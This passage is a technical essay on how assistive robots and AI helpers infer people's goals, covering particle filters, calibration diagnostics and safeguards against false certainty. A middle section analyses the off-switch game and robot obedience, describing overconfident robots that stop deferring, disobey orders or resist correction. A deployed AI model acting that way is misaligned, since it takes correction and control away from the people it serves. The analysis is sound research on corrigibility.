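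Javdani and colleagues assume that users don't switch goals or change their actions in response to the robot. Stefanos Nikolaidis and others drop this assumption by giving each user an "adaptability", which measures how likely they are to change goals in response to the robot's help and which the robot learns during the task. Javdani and colleagues consider that model more general but computationally intractable for continuous movement.

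### Helping at home and in Minecraft

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper that works alongside someone setting a table or stocking a fridge in a simulated home. A neural network proposes 20 of the 661 possible goals, called particles, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each. If the person does something that isn't in the plan predicted for a particle, the helper deletes that particle. When none are left, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 more.

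This inference is harsh because a single unexpected action eliminates a hypothesis. But regular new proposals limit how long a mistake can last, unless the network keeps repeating it.

The helper then values each possible subgoal e by

V(e) = p(e) × (steps saved) − (helper's own steps) − 5 × (added disturbance to the home)

where p(e) is the share of particles that include the subgoal. Suppose all 20 particles agree that the person needs plates, but 14 put them on the kitchen table and 6 on the coffee table. Handing the plates over would save 12 steps and cost the helper 8. Putting them on the kitchen table would save 16 if that is the right place and cost 10. If both disturb the home equally, handing them over is worth 4 and placing them is worth 0.7 × 16 − 10 = 1.2, so the helper hands them over. If all 20 particles had drifted to the kitchen table, placing the plates would be worth 6,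 and the helper would risk putting them on the wrong table.

NOPA sped up the work more than any other method tested, except a helper that was told the true goal. It beat a helper that acted on the network's single most probable goal, and its advantage was larger when the network had trained on 300 examples instead of 6,000. That fits the idea that considering several goals matters most when the network's guesses are poor. However, the single-goal helper also lacked inverse planning, which was important by itself. In a fairer comparison, NOPA also beat a helper that used NOPA's inference but took the most common first step across its plans. How a helper uses its uncertainty therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it has any.

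The helper could also put things back if it found they weren't needed, which reduces the harm from a wrong guess. Without this ability, it caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home. When ten people took the place of the simulated resident in 40 trials, the methods ranked in the same order. Puig and colleagues measured how accurate the inferred goals were, but not whether the particle shares were calibrated.

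*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger set of goals. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible houses. No assistant could list them all, so a neural network predicts a separate distribution over ten block types for each location in the grid.

Treating the parts of a goal as independent should do less harm here than in mean-field inference, because the network is trained to predict 80% when the correct probability is 80%. The game's score is also roughly a sum over locations, since a correct action earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the assistant can estimate the value of its next block without knowing how the blocks depend on each other. Those dependencies still matter when the assistant learns about the goal from the person's actions. If it builds a wall too high and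 the person breaks one block, the network processes the whole history again and lowers its predictions for the rest of the top row. The assistant then removes those blocks itself.

Because the network makes new predictions after each simulated human action, the assistant can plan over future beliefs. The penalty for an error is also small. Placing a block gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so a block with a 70% chance of being right would still be worth placing if the network reported 99%, but reporting 99% instead of 40% would make an expected loss of 0.2 points look like a gain of 0.98.

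With a simulated builder, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with a standard learning method that didn't separate predicting the goal from acting on it built 7%. Sixteen people rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

One experiment comes close to testing the effect of a worse belief. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalised it for drifting from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% to 18.1%. The margins of error overlap, and the study did not measure calibration, so the result is only suggestive. Removing the network's memory reduced the share to about zero, which is less surprising because the network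 could no longer build up evidence over time.

### Stuck at the wrong bottle

The clearest examples of a robot confidently helping with the wrong goal come from shared control. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for failures in a published implementation of hindsight optimisation. A simulated user steers a robot arm towards one of two or three bottles on a table, and the robot infers which bottle the user wants and helps reach it. Each search covered 10,000 scenarios, varying the bottle positions and steering errors, and kept the scenarios where the task took longest.

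Unsurprisingly, the robot went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the steering was poor. But it also failed with nearly perfect steering if one bottle stood directly behind the other. As the arm passed close to the near bottle on its way to the far one, the robot became overconfident that the near bottle was the goal. The arm stayed there until the ten seconds ran out, even though the user kept steering towards the far bottle.

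Two things combined to cause this. In the robot's model, the cost of reaching a bottle was constant at a distance and dropped once the arm was near, so the robot assigned almost all the probability to the nearby bottle. The simulated user's commands also weakened as the arm approached the next point on their path, and the robot's own pull towards the near bottle cancelled them out. A real user could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have had to "fight" the robot. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the drop in cost, the robot reached the right bottle.

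The false certainty here came from the model, not from a computational shortcut. A particle filter that had dropped the far bottle as a possible goal would cause the same struggle, but changing the cost function wouldn't help in that case. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also reproduced some of their scenarios on a real robot arm with a joystick. Because they searched for failures, their results don't show how common such failures are.

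They used the same search on linear blending, which failed differently. If the person steered round one side of an obstacle and the robot round the other, the average of the two safe paths could hit it. Hindsight optimisation avoided this because the robot treats the person's input as evidence and plans a single movement. Blending leaves more control with the person, but it isn't necessarily safer when the robot's belief is wrong.

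A confident mistake can also be almost harmless. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) describes a person and a robot sharing a set of tasks. As the person walked to one place, the robot assigned a probability of 0.9 to a different destination near the same path. It slowed down to keep out of the way, then carried on once the person had arrived. Because the robot responded to its wrong belief by being careful, the whole job still took 77 seconds, which was about average.

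### Why false certainty removes the reason to defer

A person can usually tell an assistant that it is wrong, but the assistant still has to interpret the correction. Suppose it believes that people name the wrong drink 5% of the time, and the person says "coffee, please". If the assistant was 70% confident that the person wanted tea, its confidence drops to 11%. If it was 99% confident, it drops only to 84%, so the assistant still favors tea and asks another question instead of serving coffee. If it was 100% confident, the correction has no effect.

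Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study whether an assistant has a reason to let a person intervene at all. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can go ahead, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the gain from letting them decide is

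Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the right drink is worth 5 and the wrong one −10. At 70%, making tea is worth 0.5 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 3.5, because they would stop the robot whenever it was wrong, so Δ is 3. At a reported 99%, Δ is only 0.1. At 100% it is zero, so a robot that is certain neither gains nor loses by deferring to someone who never makes mistakes.

Any further consideration can then change the robot's decision. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. At 70%, letting them decide is worth about 3.2, still far more than acting alone. At a reported 99%, letting them decide seems to be worth 4.70 and acting alone 4.85, so the robot acts alone. If the true probability is 70%, this leaves the person about 2.7 worse off on average than letting them decide.

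For a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is its slope, which measures how well their decisions track what is good for them. P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is the only reason to defer, and it is proportional to the robot's variance. An approximation that halves the standard deviation cuts that variance to a quarter, so the robot has less reason to defer even though the person is just as reliable.

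*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tested the effect of approximation directly. In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot saw 30 noisy choices by a simulated person and had to decide whether to act, do nothing or defer. It computed its belief about the person's preferences in four ways. One kept only the single most probable set of preferences, as an ordinary neural network would. Two fitted a bell curve to the posterior, and the last sampled from the posterior without assuming that shape.

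The robot that used only its single best guess never deferred. The other three made fairly similar decisions, with the sampling method closest to optimal. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that being approximately Bayesian is much better than ignoring uncertainty. That is encouraging for mild approximations, but the test was easy because its assumptions give the posterior only one peak. A bell curve therefore can't miss a second goal, as the variational fit to the bedroom and bathroom temperatures did.

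They also prove that if communication carries any penalty, a certain robot never defers, even to a person who never makes mistakes. They advise anyone who wants to keep the off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating with them. But questions take up people's time, so some penalty is hard to avoid.

### Would justified certainty deserve less deference?

But an assistant that really is right 99% of the time should defer less to a person who errs 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also found that the robot produced the most value when the spread of its belief matched the true posterior. Making it less certain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

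In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that infers what a person values from the orders that person repeatedly gives. If the robot's model is correct, acting on its posterior mean is never worse on average than obeying every order, and it is better unless the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are actually best. Unreliable people eventually gain the most, though the robot learns more slowly from them.

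The reply depends on the certainty being justified, and an assistant can't tell that from the number alone, because a 99% that comes from strong evidence looks the same as one that comes from lost particles. Suppose the robot reports 99% on many occasions, and on a few of them the correct figure is 70%. With the values above, acting alone gains about 0.15 each time the 99% is correct and loses about 2.7 each time it isn't. Deferring is therefore better on average if more than about one in nineteen of those reports should have been 70%. This means the robot needs to be right at least 97.4% of the time when it reports 99%. In the 2020 tests of SIPS on Intrusion Detection, the true goal seems to have received a probability near zero in about a fifth of the cases with imperfect planners, far more than the 2.6% error rate this allows.

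Milli and colleagues found the same reversal when the robot's model was wrong. If the model left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot became overconfident, disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers recommend erring on the side of including too many features.

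Approximations don't always reduce obedience. A robot that ignores its prior and uses the preferences that best fit the orders will follow the person's first order as long as some plausible preferences would make following it the best choice, whereas the theoretically optimal robot might not. This is compatible with the finding that a robot with a single best guess never defers, because the robot in that finding has to decide whether hearing from the person is worthwhile, while this one has already heard the order and fits its guess to it.

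That early obedience also lets the robot check its model. Milli and colleagues had the robot follow the first ten orders regardless and calculate how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to obey that order. A rate well below 100% suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one that trusted its model from the start when the model lacked features, and just as well when the model was complete.

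## Tests that reveal an unreliable inference

An assistant's stated probability doesn't show whether the inference behind it is reliable, so checking that requires separate tests. Some tests examine the assistant's own samples and can run after every action. Others need simulated people whose goals the tester already knows.

### Effective sample size

Many particle filters already compute the effective sample size (ESS), which depends only on the weights and takes almost no compute. In principle, the ESS is the number of samples from the exact posterior that would give an estimate as precise as the one from the N weighted particles.

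ESS = N × (variance using N exact samples) / (variance using N weighted particles)

These variances are usually impossible to compute, so people use one divided by the sum of squared weights instead. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) retraced the derivation of this formula from the definition and found assumptions that rarely hold. The derivation leaves out the bias from normalising the weights, which can be large with few particles. It assumes that every particle is drawn independently from a single distribution, which is no longer true once a filter resamples. It also relies on two approximations with no guaranteed accuracy.

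As a result, the ESS doesn't depend on what the particles are or which quantity the assistant is estimating. The same particles might estimate the probability of tea well and that of a rare goal badly, but both estimates have the same ESS. Resampling also makes all the weights equal, so the formula then returns N even if every particle is a copy of the same one. In the kitchen example, the ESS was 5.4 after the person opened the tea tin. Resampling raises it to 10, even in the 68% of runs where every coffee and soup particle is deleted.

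Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, treat a low effective sample size (ESS) as a symptom of trouble but warn that a high one doesn't imply good behaviour. A low ESS can also be misleading. Elvira, Martino and Robert give an example where widely spread samples estimate an average better than exact samples would, although the ESS formula indicates a loss of efficiency.

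### A near-perfect score with 87% missing

In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) constructed a sampler that reproduced one of the target distribution's eight well-separated peaks exactly but never visited the other seven. It missed 87% of the probability, yet its effective sample size (ESS) was between 97.9% and 99.6% of the maximum. The ESS was high because every sample came from that one peak, where the sample weights (probability under the target divided by probability under the sampler) were almost equal. Trained neural networks that covered two of the eight peaks had an ESS of 91% to 97% of the maximum while missing 78% to 87% of the probability.

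Similarly, the filter with ten tea particles still has an ESS of 10 after the person takes out the coffee grinder, although the exact probability of coffee is now 71%.

ESS does fall when the approximation includes every goal but in the wrong proportions, provided there are enough samples. Suppose an assistant draws goals from the shortcut that gave tea, coffee and soup probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after the kettle, then reweights them towards the exact posterior. With thousands of draws, the ESS is about 16% of its maximum, a clear warning. With ten draws, there is a 74% chance that all ten are tea, in which case the ESS is again at its maximum.

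Xu's proposed check looks for what the sampler missed. It searches for peaks from many starting points, estimates each peak's share of the probability from its height and curvature, and counts how many of the sampler's draws fall nearest to each. The missing probability is

M = Σ_j max(p_j − q_j, 0)

where p_j is the estimated share of peak j and q_j is the sampler's share. On three artificial targets, the check estimated M to within about 0.02 or better for 2.7% of the computation used to train the sampler. Finding one point on a missed peak is much easier than retraining a sampler to cover it.

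The idea behind the search carries over to goals, although the search itself uses slopes and curvatures, which a list of drinks doesn't have. The assistant can propose a fresh set of goals, score each by its prior times the likelihood of everything the person has done, and compare the result with the filter's belief. After the grinder, this gives coffee 0.71, soup 0.003 and tea 0.28, while the filter gives tea 1, so M is 0.72. The assistant could run this check while helping, but it would have to plan for each new candidate.

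Approximate inference can only find goals that its search proposes. If each proposal has a 5% chance of suggesting the true goal, ten proposals miss it 60% of the time. Xu proves that no finite number of queries can rule out a missed peak in the probability distribution, and suggests checking whether a search four times as large finds more peaks. Sixteen of 60 test cases passed this check, and the estimate was accurate in 15 of them. In the other, both searches found the same four of eight peaks. On a model of a 13-atom cluster with about 1,500 local energy minima, the method was reliable only at temperatures so low that one minimum held all the probability and missing the others did not matter.

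### Counting distinct hypotheses

Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, address the problem of particles that duplicate one another. Their "effective number of proposals" (ENP) is for methods that draw samples from several proposals at once:

ENP = 1 / Σ_n v_n² ρ_n

Here v_n is proposal n's share of the total weight. The factor ρ_n is 1 if no other proposal's samples lie nearby, and rises as proposals overlap. The test used a target with five peaks.

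| Arrangement | ESS as a share of the maximum | ENP |
|---|---|---|
| Five proposals on five different peaks | 79% | 5.0 |
| Five proposals on the same peak | 73% | 1.0 |
| Six proposals, three on each of two peaks | 79% | 2.0 |

For a goal filter, each particle can count as a proposal, and two particles can count as overlapping if they have the same goal. The formula then reduces to 1 / Σ_g p_g², an effective number of goals. Ten particles that share the tea goal but have different plans have an ENP of 1, no matter how evenly they are weighted.

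But a low count is sometimes correct. After the tea tin, the exact posterior has an effective count of 1.08 goals, and a filter that has lost coffee and soup has a count of 1.00. The count is more revealing after an action that fits every goal equally well, because such an action doesn't change the exact posterior, so it shouldn't change the count either.

The measure also worked well as a signal for rejuvenation. In a test where all the proposals started collapsed together, Mousavi and Elvira replaced some of them whenever the ENP fell below 2.5. On average, this happened 1.15 times per run, and the method reached 4.90 of the five peaks. Using a low ESS as the signal triggered 22 replacements per run and reached 4.75 peaks.

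### The largest weights

The Pareto k diagnostic checks whether a few large weights dominate an estimate. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) apply it to variational inference in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. They draw samples from the fitted distribution and weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the fit. They then fit a curve to the largest ratios, which would be the top 95 of 1,000 samples. k describes how slowly the tail of this curve falls. Above 0.5, the variance of the ratios is infinite, and above 0.7, the estimates converge too slowly to be useful. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which introduced the method, recommends that software warn the user when k exceeds 0.7.

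In one regression, k was 0.61 when the fitting continued until it met a strict stopping rule and 4.4 when it stopped at the software's default. An assistant could compute k for each user if it had a few hundred samples. With ten particles, it would be fitting a curve to only two ratios.

Pareto k shares ESS's main weakness, which is that it can look perfect when the approximation has missed a peak. In the heating example, the best single bell curve covered only the 18°C peak, which held 80% of the probability. The ratio is 0.8 everywhere on that curve, so k is 0, a perfect result. A curve on 23°C would get the same k, although it would be wrong four times in five. Yao and colleagues give an example of the same form and call the diagnostic local. They add that a peak missed in one parameter of a large model usually makes the whole fit bad enough to notice. In a model of leukaemia data with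 7,129 variables, k was 9.8, and the fit had missed a peak.

### Simulated people with known goals

Simulation-based calibration tests an inference on simulated users whose goals the tester knows. The tester draws a goal from the prior, simulates what someone with that goal would do, runs the assistant's inference on the behaviour, and records the most probable goal and its probability. After many repetitions, the tester compares these probabilities with how often the inferred goal was correct.

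Suppose the assistant draws two particles from the kitchen prior and weights them by whether the person fills the kettle. This table gives the average result over 1,000 simulated mornings.

| Stated probability of the favourite | Mornings | Right if calibrated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 359 | 199 | 152 |
| 60–70% | 261 | 169 | 106 |
| 100% | 380 | 380 | 160 |

The assistant is right about 42% of the time whatever it reports. It reports 100% whenever both particles happen to hold the same drink. Exact inference gives tea 59% after the kettle and 41% otherwise, and it is right on 300 of 510 mornings and 200 of 490. (Expected coverage, the measure used for trained networks, summarises the same kind of simulation.)

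The formal version uses ranks. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to discrete quantities such as goals. The tester draws several goals from the assistant's posterior, orders them by some numerical quantity, and finds where the true goal falls, breaking ties at random. If the inference is exact, every position is equally likely. This test is stricter than checking that the posteriors average out to the prior. A filter that drifts to a single drink by copying passes the averaging check, but the true goal comes before or after all of its draws too often.

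If the tester orders the draws only by numbers assigned to the drinks, an assistant that ignores the evidence and repeats its prior will pass. Modrák and colleagues recommend also ordering the draws by the likelihood of the observed data. In their example, this check needed only a handful of simulations to expose an inference that ignored all the data. It needed about 20 to reliably detect one that ignored one observation in three, and ignoring one in twenty left only a small discrepancy after 1,000. A filter that mishandles one action in a long sequence could therefore pass.

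Errors can also cancel, for instance if the assistant favours tea too much in some situations and too little in others. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) focus the test on the situation at hand by drawing from the posterior given the real data, simulating further data, and rerunning the inference on the real and simulated data together. They tested two mathematically equivalent ways of writing a model. Both passed 500 rounds of the ordinary test, but each failed the focused test on one of two datasets.

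The ordinary test belongs before deployment because it repeats the inference many times. The focused test takes only seconds with a trained network, so an assistant could run it for a particular user. For a particle filter, the reruns have to start with fresh particles. If every remaining particle represents a user who wants tea, every simulated person will want tea, and a filter that continues from those particles will infer tea every time.

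A test of a shortened search can also mislead if the simulated people use the same short search. In the example of the gem behind a locked door, the assistant's search stopped before finding that the door needs a key. If the tester simulates people with that search, those who want the gem will walk straight to the door and the inference will look calibrated. With the full search, they walk west towards the key. After ten steps west, the assistant is 99.3% sure that the person wants the book, and it is right half the time.

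These tests check the inference against the assistant's own model. Modrák and colleagues point out that simulation cannot reveal a mismatch between that model and the process that produced the real data. For example, an assistant whose model assumes that tea tins hold tea could pass every round and still misread someone who keeps ground coffee in one.

### Exact answers and repeated runs

Comparing the assistant's probabilities with an exact posterior computed over every possible goal reveals any error in them, including errors that cancel across situations. This is feasible only on small problems, which are easy for approximate methods, so the tester should scale down the approximation too. For example, three particles drawn uniformly from 48 words miss the true word about as often as fifty drawn from the 807 in Block Words. The comparison doesn't reveal errors caused by a short planning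 search unless the exact calculation plans further ahead than the assistant does.

An assistant can test its inference during use by repeating it with different random numbers, since this doesn't require knowing the exact answer. Suppose five independent filters start from the exact posterior after the kettle, and each drifts until it holds only one drink. All five settle on the same drink only 7% of the time. In the other 93%, they would give conflicting answers, each with a stated probability of 100%, which would reveal the error. Runs of Open-Ended SIPS with two particles disagreed in much the same way in Block Words.

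Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an inference is reliable than disagreement is that it is unreliable. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, note that several Markov chains may all start near the same peak and agree because none has left it. Five runs will also agree if they all omit coffee from the list of goals or all use the same short search. Splitting 100 particles into five runs of 20 also makes each run more likely to lose a goal than a single run of 100.

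### Bounding the error from both sides

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) introduced bidirectional Monte Carlo, which estimates the total probability of the observed behaviour, the denominator in Bayes' rule. An ordinary particle filter also estimates this, by multiplying together the average likelihoods of successive actions. The logarithm of its estimate is too low on average, and the chance that it is too high by more than b nats is below e^(−b). A second run, started from an exact posterior sample, gives an upper bound. Such a sample is available for simulated users but not for real ones, because the goal used to generate the simulated behaviour is itself a sample from the exact posterior.

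For a particle filter, the second run fixes one particle to the true goal and protects it from deletion during resampling. Suppose the simulated person wants coffee, but all ten particles in the ordinary run represent tea by the time the grinder appears. That run estimates the grinder's probability as 0.01. A run with one protected coffee particle and nine tea particles estimates it as 0.099. The exact value, 0.034, lies between the two estimates, whose logs differ by log 9.9, or 2.3 nats.

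Grosse, Ancha and Roy prove that the average gap is at least as large as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions between the exact posterior and the distribution of the sampler's output. A small average gap therefore guarantees that this distribution is close to the exact posterior. They checked the bound on grids of 49 squares, where they could compute the true divergence. When a barrier separated the peaks, the divergence was 1.09 and the bound was 1.18. On an easy problem, the divergence was 0.005 and the bound was 0.07, which was loose but still correctly indicated a small error. For real data, they suggest simulating similar data and checking that the sampler behaves similarly on both. This check is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on the real data.

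*AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) doesn't require a known goal. It compares a fast inference program with a slower one that the tester trusts, such as a particle filter with hundreds of thousands of particles. A program's output usually depends on many internal random choices, so the probability that it returns a given answer is hard to compute. AIDE estimates that probability by sampling ways the program could have reached the answer, then uses the estimates to bound the divergence between the two programs' output distributions.

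In one test, a sampler missed one of two peaks, though its estimate of the total probability suggested that it had nearly converged. AIDE detected the missing peak. In another test, where exact inference was possible, using a good particle filter as the reference gave nearly the same results as using the exact posterior. The estimated divergence fell as the fast program used more particles, so a designer can use AIDE to decide how many particles an assistant needs. AIDE is too slow to use during assistance, doesn't yet work well for Markov chains, and can't detect an error that both programs share.

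Both methods can miss certainty that comes from copying alone, because they measure the distribution of a single answer over many runs. A filter that starts from the exact posterior and drifts to one drink still settles on each drink with the correct probability across runs. If the observed actions are equally likely under every goal, the filter's estimate of their total probability is also exact in every run, so the bidirectional gap is zero. The table of stated confidence and accuracy would reveal the problem immediately, as would a few repeated runs.

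### Predicting the next action

An assistant can also check its belief against the real person. Before each action, it computes how probable that action is:

P(next action) = Σ_g P(g | actions so far) P(next action | g, situation)

An assistant can test its belief about a person's goals by predicting the person's next action. If the person keeps doing things that the assistant considered very unlikely, something is wrong with the belief or the model. Elvira and Martino report that several recent diagnostics for particle filters use such predictions. The assistant has to make each prediction before it sees the action because, as Säilynoja and colleagues warn, checking a belief against the data that produced it uses the data twice and can make the fit look too good.

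A single surprising action is weak evidence that an inference is unreliable. After the tea tin, the particle filter with only tea particles gives the grinder a probability of 0.01, but exact inference gives it only 0.034. The two methods differ much more on the next action. Suppose the person now takes out a paper filter, which people who want coffee do with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.01. Exact inference has already shifted towards coffee and gives this action a probability of 0.64, while the particle filter still gives it 0.01. The probability of both actions together is about 2% under exact inference and 0.01% under the particle filter.

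A wrong goal can also predict behaviour well for a while. As the person walks west to fetch the key, the assistant becomes increasingly sure they want the book, and it gives each step a probability approaching the 0.62 that exact inference gives. The assistant's predictions become worse only when the person turns back, and even then it gives the first step east a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.5.

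Unlike simulation, this check can reveal a wrong model of the person, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong model from a bad computation. Repeating the inference with more particles or a longer search can help tell the two apart. If the surprises disappear, the approximation probably caused them. An assistant that also infers β may instead explain the surprises by concluding that the person is careless.

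### Which failures each test would catch

None of the papers that propose or analyse these tests applies them to people's goals, so the table is based on how each test works. "Lost goal" means a goal that the filter deleted or never sampled, and "narrow network" means a network that gives too much probability to the goal it ranks as most likely.

| Test | Lost goal | Shortened search | Narrow network | During assistance? |
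|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | No | No | With many samples and a planner to reweight them | Yes |
| Search for missing goals | If the search proposes it | No | Yes, with a planner to score goals | Yes |
| Effective number of goals | Shows a low count but not its cause | No | No | Yes |
| Pareto k | No | No | Sometimes, for continuous goals | Yes, with enough samples |
| Simulation-based calibration | Yes | If simulated people search further | Yes | Focused version only |
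| Exact enumeration | Yes | If it searches further | Yes | Small problems only |
| Repeated runs | Often | No | Only with separately trained networks | Yes |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Once an action points to the lost goal | No | Not directly | No |
| AIDE | If it changes the average output | If the reference searches further | Yes | No |
| Predicting the next action | Once actions contradict the belief | Late or never | Over many users | Yes |

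Errors from a shortened search are the hardest to catch because most of the tests score goals with the same planner that produced them. The errors repeat from run to run, the weights still look healthy, and the mistaken inference can even predict the person's next steps correctly. A test can expose these errors reliably only if some part of it plans further than the assistant does.

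## Safeguards in the inference and in the assistance

A designer can guard against false certainty by making the inference less likely to rule out the true goal, and by limiting what the assistant does in case that happens anyway. Most fixes to the inference take extra computation, and most limits on the assistance make it slower or less helpful.

### Reserving particles for every goal

The most direct repair is to prevent resampling from deleting a goal's last particle. *HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small robotic airship. A person pushes the blimp or calls out "go left", and the blimp infers which of several places they want it to go. Each particle combines a fixed destination with a way of getting there, and resampling always leaves a minimum number of particles on each destination. With both pushes and voice commands, the blimp identified the right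 destination within five interactions in 86% of trials. This figure measures the whole system's accuracy, so it doesn't show what the reserved particles contributed or whether the beliefs were calibrated.

The weight given to reserved particles affects the accuracy of the belief. In the kitchen, the exact posterior after the tea tin is 0.96 for tea, 0.03 for coffee and 0.01 for soup. Suppose a filter with ten particles reserves one for coffee and one for soup. If those two keep their small weights, the belief stays exact, and the coffee grinder then raises coffee to the correct 0.71. If all ten get equal weights, as in the blimp's filter, tea drops to 0.8 without any new evidence, and the grinder raises coffee to 0.91. Equal weights therefore make the filter less confident in tea than the evidence warrants, and then shift its belief too far toward coffee.

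Reserving particles works only for goals on the list, and it takes at least one particle per goal. In the hardest round of Block Words that would be 807 particles, which would take at least as much computation as considering every word.

### Bringing back lost goals

Rejuvenation lets a lost goal return without permanently reserving a place for it. SIPS includes two rejuvenation moves, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed to run straight after resampling. The goal move proposes a new goal g′ for a particle, favouring goals that seem close to the person's current situation, and simulates a new history of plans for it. It then accepts the change with probability min(1, α), where

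α = [P(g′) P(o | new plans) Q(g)] / [P(g) P(o | old plans) Q(g′)]

Here o is everything observed so far, and Q is the probability of proposing each goal. A new goal that explains the behaviour better usually replaces the old one, and a worse one occasionally does, which keeps the posterior correct in the long run.

The goal move's new history for a new goal rarely follows the person's path closely, so the filter rejects many of these proposals. The replanning move keeps the goal and the plausible part of the history, then plans again from roughly where the simulated person's path diverged from the real one's. Both moves need extra planning, and the goal move takes longer as the history grows because it starts from the beginning.

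Suppose all ten kitchen particles have tea as the goal when the grinder appears, and the goal move proposes the three drinks equally often. Given the actions, coffee is now 2.5 times as probable as tea, so the filter accepts every proposal of coffee. After one move per particle, on average a third of the particles have coffee as the goal. After five moves, 68% do, close to the exact posterior probability of 71%.

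But SIPS would not run the moves at that point, because it runs them when the effective sample size is low, and ten equally weighted tea particles have the highest possible effective sample size. It would have run them earlier, just after the tea tin, when coffee was still improbable. One goal move per particle then leaves the particle filter with no coffee particles 91% of the time.

A better trigger would respond to how badly every particle explains the latest action. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses such a trigger, though not to infer people's goals. Its filter adds particles when their total weight after an observation is too low, even if the weights are equal. The filter can temporarily exceed its set number of particles, so the extra computation comes just after a surprise, when an assistant may also need to respond quickly.

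Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left both moves out of their reported tests because ten particles per goal did well enough without them, so those tests don't show whether the moves help.

### Broader proposals and more particles

If the proposal rarely suggests the true goal, rejuvenation rarely restores it. The usual remedy is to mix the proposal with something broader:

Q_mix(g) = (1 − ε) Q(g) + ε P(g)

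Since Q_mix(g) is never less than εP(g), correcting for the proposal can't multiply a goal's weight by more than 1/ε. In the earlier example, the proposal drew "chump", the most probable word, only 5% of the time, so twenty draws missed it in 36% of runs. If one draw in five instead picks evenly among the three plausible words, the miss rate falls to 10%. The correction also then gives "chump" about nine times the weight of another word, instead of twenty.

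The drawback is that a fifth of the planning goes to goals that the cues don't suggest. The benefit also shrinks as the broad part covers more goals. If it covered all 807 words evenly, any particular word would come up about once in 4,000 draws. Wang and colleagues, who place spare particles at random positions, note that their method needs many particles to cover the possible intents.

An assistant can also use more particles when an action is surprising, as long as the extra particles are new guesses and not copies of existing ones. At the speeds Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured in Block Words, using twenty particles for the most surprising tenth of actions and two for the rest would take an average of 0.12 seconds per action, about a quarter of the time that using twenty throughout takes.

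### Tempered weights

Tempering raises each weight to a power τ between 0 and 1, so that resampling favors the highest weights less strongly. With τ = 0.5, the kitchen weights after the tea tin change from 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.79, 0.13 and 0.08. The chance that all ten new particles hold tea drops from 68% to 9%.

The filter should then multiply each surviving particle's weight by w^(1−τ), where w is its weight before tempering. Without this correction, the filter would permanently discount the evidence from the kettle and the tin, and the grinder would raise the probability of coffee to 0.93 instead of 0.71. With the correction, the only drawback of tempering is the computation spent on unlikely goals.

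In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested tempering on mathematics problems. Their particles are partial solutions written by a language model, and a second model scores each solution as it grows. The second model often gives high scores to early steps that poorly predict whether the answer will be right, so an ordinary filter commits to those solutions too soon. Their method flattens the resampling weights when the effective sample size falls to half its maximum or less, but only during the first half of a solution.

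The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two competition exams, averaged over budgets of 2 to 32 particles. The last two columns give more weight to the small budgets.

| Exam and model size | Ordinary filter | Tempered filter | Ordinary, small budgets | Tempered, small budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 1.5 billion parameters | 9.0 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| AIME 2024, 7 billion | 21.6 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 16.1 |
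| AIME 2025, 1.5 billion | 4.5 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| AIME 2025, 7 billion | 19.8 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 22.0 |

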